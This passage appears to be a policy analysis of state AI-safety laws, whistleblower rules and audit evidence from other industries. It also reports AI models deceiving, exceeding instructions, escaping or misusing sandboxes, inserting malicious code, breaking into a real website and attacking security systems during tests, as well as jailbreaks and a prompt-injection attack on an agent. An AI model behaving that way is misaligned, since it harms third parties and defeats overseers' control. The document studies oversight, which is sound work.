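An AI version could collect cases in which an agent left its test environment, reached the internet without permission or tampered with its logs, and then warn every developer. It would work best if the body that received the reports could not sue the companies. California only partly separates receiving reports from enforcement, since Cal OES receives incident reports but the attorney general may also handle them and pass them on. A company could also abuse immunity by reporting a reckless decision as an honest mistake. The aviation rules deal with this by protecting only violations that were not deliberate, and an AI scheme would need someone able to tell which violations were deliberate.

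### Which employees the law protects

Employees may know about an incident that their company has not reported. SB 53 gives special protection to a "covered employee", which Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines as one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. According to the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, this could include anyone with some responsibility for information security, or only the few people who work on catastrophic risk. A court may have to decide which reading applies.

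A covered employee may report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the danger exists. All other employees can rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of any legal violation. Those violations now include breaches of SB 53, such as failing to report an incident, misleading the public about catastrophic risk or not following the company's own framework.

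The protection covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. A covered employee can also use the attorney general's whistleblower hotline. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. A court can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and to pay the employee's legal fees if the employee wins (Counsel Stack, 2025).

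Large developers must also let covered employees report concerns anonymously inside the company. They must update the employee who made a report every month on the investigation, and share reports every quarter with directors and senior officers, except those a report accuses. Someone on the OpenAI team that saw the forbidden internet access in late May could have used this channel, if their job made them a covered employee and they believed in good faith that the access showed a catastrophic danger. The first monthly update would have been due in late June, before testing resumed in July. Directors might not have heard about the report until the end of the quarter.

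Illinois's SB 315 will create confidential reporting channels and whistleblower protections, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. New York's original RAISE Act protected employees and contractors, but the amended version has no section on whistleblowers. Workers there will have to rely on the state's general law, which the Institute for Law & AI considers broader than California's in some respects.

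### Contractors and lawful but dangerous conduct

California's legislators removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections shortly before passing it. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the law therefore does not protect outside auditors or red-teamers, whom a company hires to find weaknesses by attacking its models. These outsiders may be the first to see a danger, and they depend on the company for their next contract. Their contracts can fill some of this gap by guaranteeing them the right to warn the authorities.

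The law also makes it hard to report conduct that is dangerous but legal, because a covered employee must connect the danger to a catastrophic risk, which the law defines narrowly. The Institute for Law & AI observes that an employee who expects 49 deaths would seem to fall short of the threshold. An employee who expects hundreds of deaths in separate incidents, or a huge cyberattack that a person directs with a model's help, would also seem to fall short. Few employees could estimate such numbers confidently, and one who guesses wrong may lose the law's protection. New York's general law, by contrast, can cover a danger to a single person.

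Business groups, by contrast, argued that California's existing law already protected employees who report violations, and that "specific and substantial danger" is too subjective a test in a field where researchers often disagree about risk. A clear rule would help employees as well as companies. But protecting only employees who report violations of the law would leave out much of what safety staff can notice, because SB 53 lets companies choose most of their own safety rules.

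Even a protected report may achieve little. The Institute for Law & AI finds that the attorney general has no clear mandate to act when a company has broken no law, and that Cal OES has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. It also notes that the state's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation. A lawsuit could cost the company much more, but the employee would have to bring it.

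Outsiders can't yet tell whether anyone has used these channels, because whistleblower reports are exempt from California's public records law and the attorney general's first anonymised summary of them isn't due until January 2027. Some employees have spoken publicly instead. Mission Local reports that more than 1,000 people at leading AI companies signed a letter calling for slower development, and that an Anthropic researcher resigned over safety concerns. SB 53's whistleblower section does not protect statements to the press or the public.

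## Whether audits and disclosure reduced harm in other industries

Governments used audits, inspections and compulsory disclosure against pollution, workplace injuries and food poisoning long before they applied them to AI. Economists have studied whether some of these measures reduced harm, usually by comparing businesses that faced the measure with similar ones that did not. A trial in India provides some of the best evidence that audits can work, and also shows that they can fail badly when the company being audited chooses the auditor.

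### Gujarat's pollution auditors

Since 1996, highly polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to get an outside firm to audit them every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney smoke, and reports to the state's pollution regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, as AI companies will in Illinois. Gujarat had some safeguards that Illinois lacks. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate.

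The safeguards did not work. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant, cost roughly 40,000 rupees. Many auditors apparently did not take all the measurements. The regulator distrusted the reports and gave them only a cursory review. The plants went to court to abolish the audits because the regulator did not follow up on them.

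Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. They took all 473 plants that were subject to these audits in two industrial regions and randomly chose about half for a two-year trial. The trial changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
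- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

To measure how honest ordinary audits were, the colleges also took readings at some of the plants outside the trial. For dust from boiler chimneys, auditors reported that only 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit, while the colleges found that 59% did. Auditors reported readings just under the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, for 73% of plants, but only 19% of the colleges' readings fell in that range. Auditors seem to have made up figures that would pass without attracting attention. Across all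 pollutants, 29% of the readings in ordinary audits falsely showed that a plant was within the limit.

The new system reduced these false readings by about 80%. Several audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants in the trial. Better incentives therefore made auditors more honest, whether or not the trial also attracted better ones. Some dishonesty remained, since auditors in the trial still reported 39% of dust readings just under the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings.

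About six months after the last audit visits, plants in the trial were also polluting less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. These plants risked the most from an honest report, since the regulator reserved its harshest threats mainly for extreme violations. It threatened to close the plant or cut off its utilities over 70% of the time when its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when pollution was less than 50% over the limit.

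The size of the effect is uncertain. A few extremely dirty plants outside the trial account for part of the difference, and capping the highest 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues believe those readings were genuine. They tentatively estimate benefits of $7,300 and costs of $1,300 per plant.

The researchers also could not separate the effects of the four changes, although reported pollution jumped when accuracy began to affect pay. They argue that the changes support one another. An assigned auditor could still take a bribe if nobody rechecked the readings, and an auditor facing rechecks would still want to please a plant that could rehire it. The trial lasted only two years, and the colleges might eventually have started colluding with the auditors. The fees came from funds raised for the study, so the trial did not test whether a fund paid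 for by the plants would stay free of their influence.

### Where inspectors should look

The same team ran a second trial in Gujarat at the same time, in which the regulator inspected some plants more often. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) used it to study how the regulator chose which plants to visit. Half the plants received less than one inspection a year, while those the regulator expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. The researchers' model suggests that inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have. Random selection is therefore a poor way to decide where to inspect, even though it is a good way to assign auditors because it prevents favouritism.

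Research on workplace safety supports the same conclusion. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces in dangerous Californian industries that inspectors had picked at random with 409 similar ones they had not picked. Relative to the others, the inspected workplaces saw injury rates fall by 9.4% (95% confidence interval about 2% to 18%) and injury costs fall by 26%. The study found no sign that inspections reduced jobs or sales.

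The comparison was not fully random. The researchers did not know which workplaces had been in the draw, so they had to build the comparison group themselves. For this reason, a US Department of Labor review with the same title rates the evidence as "moderate".

The same researchers later studied a real lottery, which the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) used between 2001 and 2010 to decide which of 13,251 dangerous workplaces to inspect. Arnold Ventures, the foundation that funded the research, reports that the chosen workplaces had 3% fewer serious injuries over four years than those not chosen. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 7% of the time. The 3% figure understates the effect of an actual visit, since inspectors never reached about a fifth of the chosen workplaces and visited about a quarter of the others within three years.

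Johnson, Levine and Toffel's *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023) estimates that each OSHA inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction. It also finds that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing the workplaces where inspections would help most.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

Los Angeles County's restaurant hygiene grades are probably the most famous success for disclosure. The county began giving restaurants grades to display in their windows in January 1998, after a hidden-camera television report showed filthy kitchens. Inspectors had visited restaurants for years, but diners had not seen the results on the door.

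In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Jin and Leslie followed 13,544 restaurants in Los Angeles County from 1996 to 1998. At different times, cities in the county began requiring restaurants to display their hygiene grades, so the researchers could compare restaurants under different rules. Displaying grades raised inspection scores by about 5%. Before the change, a restaurant's score had not affected its revenue, but afterwards an A brought in about 5% more than a B. Inspectors might have become more generous, so Jin and Leslie also checked hospital records and found that the grades had reduced admissions for food poisoning by 20%.

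Nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide have since adopted restaurant grading. Officials or commentators cited the reported fall in illness in 61% of the public debates about adoption identified in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), by Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader. Ho and colleagues had planned a randomised trial near Seattle to build on the finding that grading reduced illness, but when they examined that finding more closely, they concluded that the evidence did not support it.

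The original study used five years of hospital data, and Ho and colleagues obtained 26 years. The longer record showed that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had hit Southern California before the grades began, and that food poisoning admissions in Los Angeles had peaked in 1994 and were already falling. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to other Southern California counties, they found nearly the same apparent effect, although none of those counties had changed its grading. The effect also disappeared when they corrected a flaw in the statistical model. They did not re-examine the findings on inspection scores and revenue.

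Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply under the same title, stood by their conclusion. They found that foodborne illness fell clearly in Los Angeles compared with central and northern California, but not significantly compared with the rest of Southern California, possibly because the grades improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, question whether grades in one county could have cut illness by a fifth across the whole region at once. The end of the outbreak is a simpler explanation. The grades probably changed how restaurants and diners behaved, but nobody has shown that fewer people fell ill as a result.

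Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018) describes a study that found the city's salmonella rate fell by 5.3% a year relative to the rest of the state after grading began. Here too, other changes in the city during those years could have contributed.

Better data may not settle the question. A few outbreaks cause the vast majority of hospital admissions for food poisoning, so admissions rise and fall whatever restaurants do. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader found that study designs strict enough to avoid false alarms would miss even substantial effects.

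### Naming violators in the local newspaper

In 2009 OSHA began sending press releases about large fines to local newspapers and trade publications. In most regions the cutoff was $40,000. A workplace fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, but OSHA was far more likely to publicise the larger fine. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) used this cutoff to measure how publicity affected other workplaces nearby.

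An OSHA press release about a workplace's safety violations led to 73% fewer violations at workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres, according to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, where Johnson worked. The effect weakened with distance but extended to 50 kilometres. Injuries also fell. A former head of OSHA said company lawyers had told him that their clients feared a press release more than a fine.

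Johnson estimates that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. The estimate depends heavily on the method, since Johnson's 2017 draft of *Regulation by Shaming* put it at 40 or more. Even the lower figure suggests that publicity is an inexpensive way to improve compliance.

The draft also found that employers improved only where unions were strong. A press release could alert workers to a danger anywhere, but workers needed bargaining power to do something about it. Johnson's 2022 slides on *Regulation by Shaming* add that the effect was larger in areas with strong local newspapers.

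Unlike an AI company's transparency report, these press releases gave the findings of OSHA's own inspectors, so readers did not have to rely on the employer's account of itself.

### When publishing a score does damage

Disclosure can also cause harm. Ho and colleagues cite a 2003 study in which Dranove and colleagues concluded that report cards on heart surgery reduced social welfare because they affected which patients received treatment.

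Suppose a surgeon operates on 80 patients who each have a 1% risk of dying and 20 sicker patients who each have a 10% risk. The expected death rate is 2.8%. By refusing the 20 sicker patients, the surgeon can reduce it to 1% without becoming more skilful, and the people who most need an operation have to look elsewhere. A report card can adjust for how ill the patients are, but surgeons may notice dangers that the adjustment misses.

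An AI company could improve its published number of incidents in a similar way, by searching its records less thoroughly.

### What the successful measures had in common

| Measure | Who checked | Who could act on the result | Effect on harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary audits in Gujarat | Auditors the plant chose and paid | The regulator, which distrusted the reports | Auditors concealed violations |
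| Reformed audits in Gujarat | Assigned auditors, with 20% of readings rechecked | The regulator, which could close plants | Pollution fell, mostly at the dirtiest plants |
| Workplace inspections | Government inspectors | The regulator, through fines | About 9% fewer injuries in the published studies |
| OSHA press releases | Government inspectors | Workers, especially where unions were strong | Fewer injuries at nearby workplaces |
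| Restaurant grades in Los Angeles | County inspectors | Diners | Disputed |

In every case where harm fell, the checkers did not depend on the business they checked, and someone could penalize the business for a bad result. Researchers could also measure the harm directly, by sampling waste water or counting injuries. The evidence for rechecking comes only from Gujarat, where it was one of several changes made together. But without the colleges' readings, nobody could have shown how false the ordinary audits were.

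Independence was not enough by itself. The Los Angeles restaurant inspectors worked for the county, but the effect of their grades on health is still in doubt because the harm was hard to measure.

### Independent auditors and rechecks for frontier AI

Gujarat's lesson about who chooses the auditor applies most directly to AI. An auditor who wants repeat business has the same reason to be lenient with an AI developer as with a dye manufacturer. METR avoids payment from the companies it assesses but still needs their permission for access. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms that stop companies from choosing a lenient auditor, and urgent work on other ways to pay for audits.

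Randomly assigning auditors would be harder for frontier AI than it was in Gujarat, which had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, any of which could measure a factory's waste water. Few organisations can assess a frontier AI company, and a new auditor would need months to understand its systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where it takes time to learn a client's business. They also note that auditors in a market with few firms may have more reason to protect their reputations, but that recent American experience suggests this does not keep reports reliable without a regulator.

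In principle, a second team could recheck an AI audit by rerunning a sample of the tests or reading the same records. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit modelled on the body that oversees American accounting firms. It could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Illinois has no such body, and its officials will see only redacted reports.

Rapid changes to AI systems would also make rechecks harder. In Gujarat the typical recheck took place ten days after the audit, when the factory was much the same. An AI company might have changed its model or filters by then, so a different result would not prove the auditor wrong. The company would have to preserve the version the auditor tested. For the same reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and want findings to lapse when those conditions change. They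 also want new reviews after a major release or a serious incident.

Surprise audits are also less useful in AI. An unannounced visit stops a factory from switching on its cleaning equipment just for the day of the audit, but an AI model may recognise a test even if nobody at the company knew it was coming.

### Harm that may not happen for decades

Measuring catastrophic harm from AI is much harder than measuring pollution. Suppose that without audits a catastrophe would happen once every 20 years on average, and that audits halve the rate. The chance of a catastrophe-free decade would be 61% without audits and 78% with them, so ten years without a catastrophe would be very weak evidence that the audits worked. Researchers could not agree on whether restaurant hygiene grades reduced food poisoning in Los Angeles, even though food poisoning is far more common.

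Officials will have to measure something else in the meantime, such as how long testers take to get past a model's safeguards or how often agents leave their test environments. Experts disagree on which of these measures best predicts a catastrophe. A company may also improve the measured figure without reducing the danger, as in the example of the surgeon. Gujarat at least had legal limits for each pollutant, whereas companies under American state laws write their own danger thresholds.

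Common harms are easier to study than rare ones. If audits covered fraud, dangerous medical advice or routine cyberattacks, researchers could count cases before and after the audits began. Success against those harms would be encouraging but would not show that the same audits could prevent someone from building a biological weapon.

### Who would act on a bad AI audit

Plants in Gujarat had good reason to believe the regulator would act, because it had cut off the electricity or water of about one in ten of the plants in the study in the year before the trial. An American state can fine a large AI company $1 million for a first violation, an amount some of these companies earn in minutes. The European Commission can restrict a model or fine a company 3% of its turnover, which is much closer to the penalties the dirtiest plants faced.

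Publicity might make up for some of this weakness. AI researchers are scarce and can easily find other jobs, so they may have the kind of bargaining power that unions gave workers in Johnson's study. But many hold shares in the company they work for and may not want to damage it. Business customers could switch to a rival if an audit found that a model leaked their data.

Customers have less reason to act on catastrophic risk. A diner who avoids a dirty restaurant also avoids food poisoning, but a customer who leaves an AI company is no safer from an attacker who uses its model. People living near a polluting factory can't protect themselves by avoiding its products either, and in Gujarat they depended on a regulator that could punish the factory. Audits of catastrophic risk will probably also need a regulator that can punish companies, because the people in danger are mostly not the company's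 customers.

### Too few companies for a trial

There are too few frontier AI companies to repeat the Gujarat trial on them. With ten companies split evenly into two groups and one measurement for each, a standard test would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect were at least about 2 standard deviations. That is more than nine times the fall in pollution in Gujarat. The companies also watch one another closely, so an audit at one might change how the others behave and hide the effect.

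A state could still test its auditors' accuracy by having a second team re-examine the evidence for a random sample of the claims they check. If auditors confirmed 40 claims at each of five companies, the second team could recheck 40 of the 200. If it found 12 of them false, that would suggest an error rate of about 30%, close to the rate of false readings in Gujarat's ordinary audits. If it found no false claims, the true rate would probably be below about 7%. The second team would need the same unredacted evidence as the auditors, so lawmakers would have to guarantee that access before the first audits begin.

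## Whether these arrangements have made AI safer

The best direct evidence that outside checks make frontier AI safer is a series of cases in which outsiders found a flaw and told the company, which then fixed it. The evidence that outsiders have changed decisions about which models to release is much weaker. No published controlled study links disclosure or audits of frontier AI to fewer people harmed.

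### Flaws that companies fixed

OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent browses the web and uses software on a person's behalf. CAISI tested it after its release in July 2025 and found two new security flaws, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). CAISI at first thought attackers could not exploit the flaws, but then combined them with a way of misleading the agent, in an attack that worked about half the time. A skilled attacker could have taken over the systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

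CAISI clearly contributed to this repair, because people were already using the product and OpenAI acted as soon as it received the report. But nobody knows whether a criminal would have found the same flaws, so the number of users the repair protected is unknown.

From May 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI changed the products, corrected how it enforced its rules and retrained some of its filters. OpenAI reports that AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger as a result. By the end, anyone developing a universal jailbreak would have set off so many alerts that OpenAI would probably have banned them before they finished.

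OpenAI gave AISI's testers advantages that real attackers lack, switching off account bans and letting them read the reasoning of the models that monitor users. This helped the testers find flaws quickly, but some of those flaws would have been much harder for an attacker to find, so fixing them may have prevented little harm.

OpenAI also recruited 16 researchers with doctorates relevant to biosafety to attack ChatGPT Agent. VentureBeat reports that 16 of their 110 attempts exceeded the company's internal risk thresholds, and that OpenAI used the findings to make fixes before launch.

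CAISI and AISI found weaknesses in the filters that guard Anthropic's models, before and after release. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes one universal jailbreak that led the company to redesign its safeguards instead of only blocking that attack. A redesign is better evidence of lasting improvement than a patch, because it may also stop related attacks that nobody has tried yet. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, credits CAISI's work with security improvements at both companies, but it cites the companies' own posts, so it does not independently confirm the improvements.

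Private assessors have also prompted repairs. METR (2026) reports that Anthropic patched some of the vulnerabilities a METR researcher found in its internal monitoring. When METR reviewed OpenAI's dangerous-capability tests for gpt-oss, it made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI said it had adopted nine (METR, 2025). Those changes improved the tests, which is a less direct way to reduce harm than repairing a safeguard.

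### How much a repair is worth

Fixing the flaws that testers find does less for safety if attackers, who need only one, can easily find others. According to a summary by the security company Penligent, OpenAI disclosed in its safety document for GPT-5.6 that AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before launch. Some took only hours to develop. OpenAI reproduced the reported attacks and took measures against them, but AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

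Fixes can also be lost when a company trains its next model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes checking GPT-6 Astra against all the jailbreaks that earlier testing had found. This protects against known attacks, but a low success rate for those attacks is a poor guide to how well the model will resist new ones.

The published cases are also a selective sample, because companies decide which repairs to announce and have little reason to publicise warnings they ignored. A fair count would include every serious finding that outsiders sent to a company, and record whether and how quickly the company fixed it and whether the tester confirmed the repair. AISI could not confirm the final repair for GPT-5.5, as The Decoder also reported.

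### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

A decision not to release a model could prevent more harm than any single repair. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the reasons were that the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what people had asked it to do without checking back for instructions (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

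These results came from alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, calls the decision "seemingly unilateral" and objects that no government had a framework for assessing the model and deciding whether it was safe to release. Jackson credits OpenAI for accepting the commercial cost, as the announcement came the day before its developer conference and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. OpenAI planned to keep using the same underlying model for later versions, and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

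Legal duties may have played some part, although the reasons OpenAI gave publicly concerned the model's behaviour rather than the law. OpenAI could have faced a penalty in California if the release had broken a promise in its framework. In May, OpenAI (2026) had published a document explaining how it complies with Californian and EU law, and noted that some of its internal practices go beyond what the law requires. If the alignment standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed was one of those practices, no law obliged OpenAI to apply it.

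Outside scrutiny may have made OpenAI more cautious. California had opened its investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August. That month, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which describes what they learned about the attack during six days at OpenAI. AISI published critical findings about GPT-6 Astra on the day OpenAI shelved the model's successor, too late for the publication to have caused that decision, but AISI may have shared its findings privately beforehand.

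OpenAI could help settle the question by publishing when it set the standard, when the model failed and which outside findings its managers had seen. Without those records, the case shows that a company can stop a release after its own tests, but not that transparency caused it to do so.

### Other delayed and altered releases

OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra for a similar reason. In August, its own evaluations could not rule out that the model had "critical" hacking ability, the highest category in the company's framework. OpenAI expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

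OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. It held back certain larger runs for longer and restarted one on 28 August. Hugging Face's announcement of the attack probably contributed to the pause. But Hugging Face was the victim, not an assessor, and OpenAI might have paused after discovering the same facts in private.

The US government had a more direct effect in June, when export controls took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market and OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. These interventions show that outsiders with power can change a release. They provide little evidence about independent assessment, because officials published no test results to justify them.

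### What a public audit did for facial analysis

An older case offers a clearer before-and-after comparison. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published an audit of commercial software that guesses whether a face belongs to a man or a woman. They named the companies, IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese developer Face++, and found that all three products made the most mistakes on women with darker skin.

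*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) retested the three products in August 2018 using the same photographs of members of parliament. It also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Error rate, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
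| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

The companies named in the audit improved quickly, and two of them did far better than Amazon and Kairos, which it had not named. This is good evidence that public criticism can lead companies to fix a specific, measurable fault. But nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos with these photographs at the time of the first audit, so they might have been improving just as fast from a worse starting point. In that case, the audit would deserve less credit. The named companies also knew which kind of test to prepare for, so their scores may have improved more than their products did in ordinary use.

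A product that classifies faces accurately can still cause harm, for example by helping police or governments watch people who have done nothing wrong. In 2020 IBM left the general facial recognition business, and Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling the technology to US police, at least temporarily. These decisions came during mass protests against police violence, so they can't be credited entirely to the audits. In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would withdraw its gender-guessing feature.

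The facial analysis audit was also easier to carry out and act on than an audit of catastrophic risk. Anyone with the photographs and an account could count the software's mistakes, and a company could reduce them without giving up a valuable product. The randomised Gujarat trial is stronger evidence that audits can work.

### Why Anthropic's better sandbox scores prove little

Anthropic tests whether its models stay inside a sandbox, an enclosed environment that it deliberately weakens for the test. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

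The order of events doesn't show that transparency caused the improvement. California's disclosure law was already in force when Anthropic released Mythos 5, so the law's existence doesn't explain why the later model did better. Opus 5.5, released in September, had already reached 3.3%, which suggests that most of the improvement came during the summer. In those months, Anthropic trained new models, disclosed three break-ins by Claude, changed some of its security practices and let in METR's assessors. There is no comparable company that made the same changes without the disclosures, so the effect of disclosure can't be separated from the effects of the other changes.

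Even the size of the improvement is uncertain. Mythos 5.2 said it suspected a test more often than other recent Claude models did, and this suspicion may have improved its score. A score from a weakened sandbox also doesn't measure harm in the real world.

GPT-6 Astra's safety results depended on the test. OpenAI called the model its most aligned to date. One of OpenAI's tests gave models a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But Jackson reports that AISI found in its own simulations that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. Both results may be correct, since the situations differed. If only OpenAI's result had been public, readers would have thought the new model was better behaved in general.

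### How transparency could make things worse

A reassuring report can lead people to drop precautions they still need. Suppose that one model in ten is dangerous, and that an assessment catches half of the dangerous ones and passes every safe one. About one in 19 of the models that pass is still dangerous. If a ministry bought models without using the assessment but took a precaution that prevented half the harm, 5% of its purchases would lead to harm. If it then bought only models that passed but dropped the precaution, that share would rise to about 5.3%.

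The danger is realistic, because a confident conclusion can rest on poor evidence. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of other evidence. It found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the conclusion, and that Anthropic had counted a missing reply to a staff survey as a "no". However, readers learned about the weakness because Anthropic had let an outsider examine the evidence, which answers this objection. If Anthropic had hidden the report, readers would have had less reason for confidence and would not have known that the evidence was weak.

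Companies may also test less if they must disclose what they find. A lawyer might advise against a test whose bad result could later appear in court. There is no good public evidence on how often this happens, and cancelled tests would leave few traces. One remedy is to require testing, as the EU does for models with systemic risk. Auditors can also compare the tests a company promised with those it ran. Regulators could promise not to punish honest reports of near misses, as in aviation.

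The money spent on audits and testing matters less than the specialists' time. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a limited audit would cost at most 0.12% of revenue for a company that has just crossed California's revenue threshold. But Anthropic kept daily contact with government testers during critical phases, and OpenAI built special versions of its systems for AISI. The engineers who do this work could otherwise be repairing safeguards. Their time seems well spent when testers find serious flaws, but much less so when several authorities request the same information in different formats, a duplication that shared standards would reduce.

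Outsiders who hold a company's secrets also become targets. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. A company can limit the damage from a worse breach by keeping the most dangerous material on its own servers, and it can fix a flaw before anyone publishes the details.

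Testing has already affected people outside the laboratory. During an AISI exercise in July 2026, models took 19 unsanctioned actions, including attempts to create fake identities and insert malicious code into an open-source project. Most involved Mythos 5, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). AISI had given the models internet access and switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. Three days after the evaluation began, it detected the activity and stopped it within about an hour.

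Irregular, a private testing company, made a simpler mistake that month. OpenAI (2026) explains that Irregular had accidentally connected a test to the internet and given its fictional target the name of a real website. The model then broke into the real website. Companies run the same experiments themselves, as the Hugging Face attack showed, so cancelling outside tests would not remove this kind of danger. Testers can reduce it by isolating the test, watching it continuously and agreeing in advance when to stop.

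### Three studies that could measure the effect

The most direct test of whether companies should choose their own auditors would be to decide at random who picks the auditor. Because there are so few companies, researchers would have to randomise the claims within each one. Suppose five companies each submit 40 claims. A lottery sends half of each company's claims to an auditor it chose and half to one that the organisers assigned. A second team then examines all 200 claims without knowing which auditor checked each one, and researchers compare the share of claims that chosen and assigned auditors wrongly confirmed. If that share were 30% for chosen auditors and 15% for assigned ones, the study would have a little over a 70% chance of detecting the difference, or less if a few careless auditors made most of the mistakes.

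The main confounder is skill, because with only a handful of auditors, the best could all end up in one group by chance. To control for this, the organisers could have each auditor work for one company that chose it and another that did not.

Repeated audits with back-checks could show whether safeguards improve after outsiders examine them. Auditors would cover a random half of a company's safeguards in spring and the rest in autumn. A second team would check the auditors' accuracy by repeating a fifth of the tests within days, on a preserved copy of the same system. In summer, a fresh team would attack both halves, and the outcome would be the number of hours it needs to find a universal jailbreak in each. A repair to one safeguard might strengthen the others too, which would make the audits look less effective than they were.

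Over several rounds of testing, the main confounder is that attackers get better tools, so the team should also attack an old, unchanged version in every round. Suppose a jailbreak takes six hours in the first year. A year later, the old version takes three hours to jailbreak and the new one takes nine. Against the same attackers, the new safeguards take three times as long to beat as the old ones. Comparing nine hours with the original six would show an increase of only 50%.

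Researchers could also use the staggered dates of the state laws, since New York's duties begin a year after California's and Illinois's audits begin a year after that. They could compare large frontier developers with companies that make similar models but fall below the revenue threshold, before and after each date. Comparing residents of the three states would not work, because companies offer the same models nationwide. Every month, the researchers would run a secret set of attacks on each company's newest public model and record the share that succeed. They would use New York's date to test the effect of requiring more detailed frameworks, and Illinois's date to test the effect of audits.

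The main confounders are lawsuits, federal testing and the aftermath of the Hugging Face attack. These affect the largest companies more than smaller developers, and could improve those companies' safeguards at the same time as the laws do. An improvement after both dates would be stronger evidence that the laws worked than an improvement after only one, though early preparation by companies would make the laws' effect look smaller. Researchers who want to include New York need to take their first measurements before 1 January 2027.
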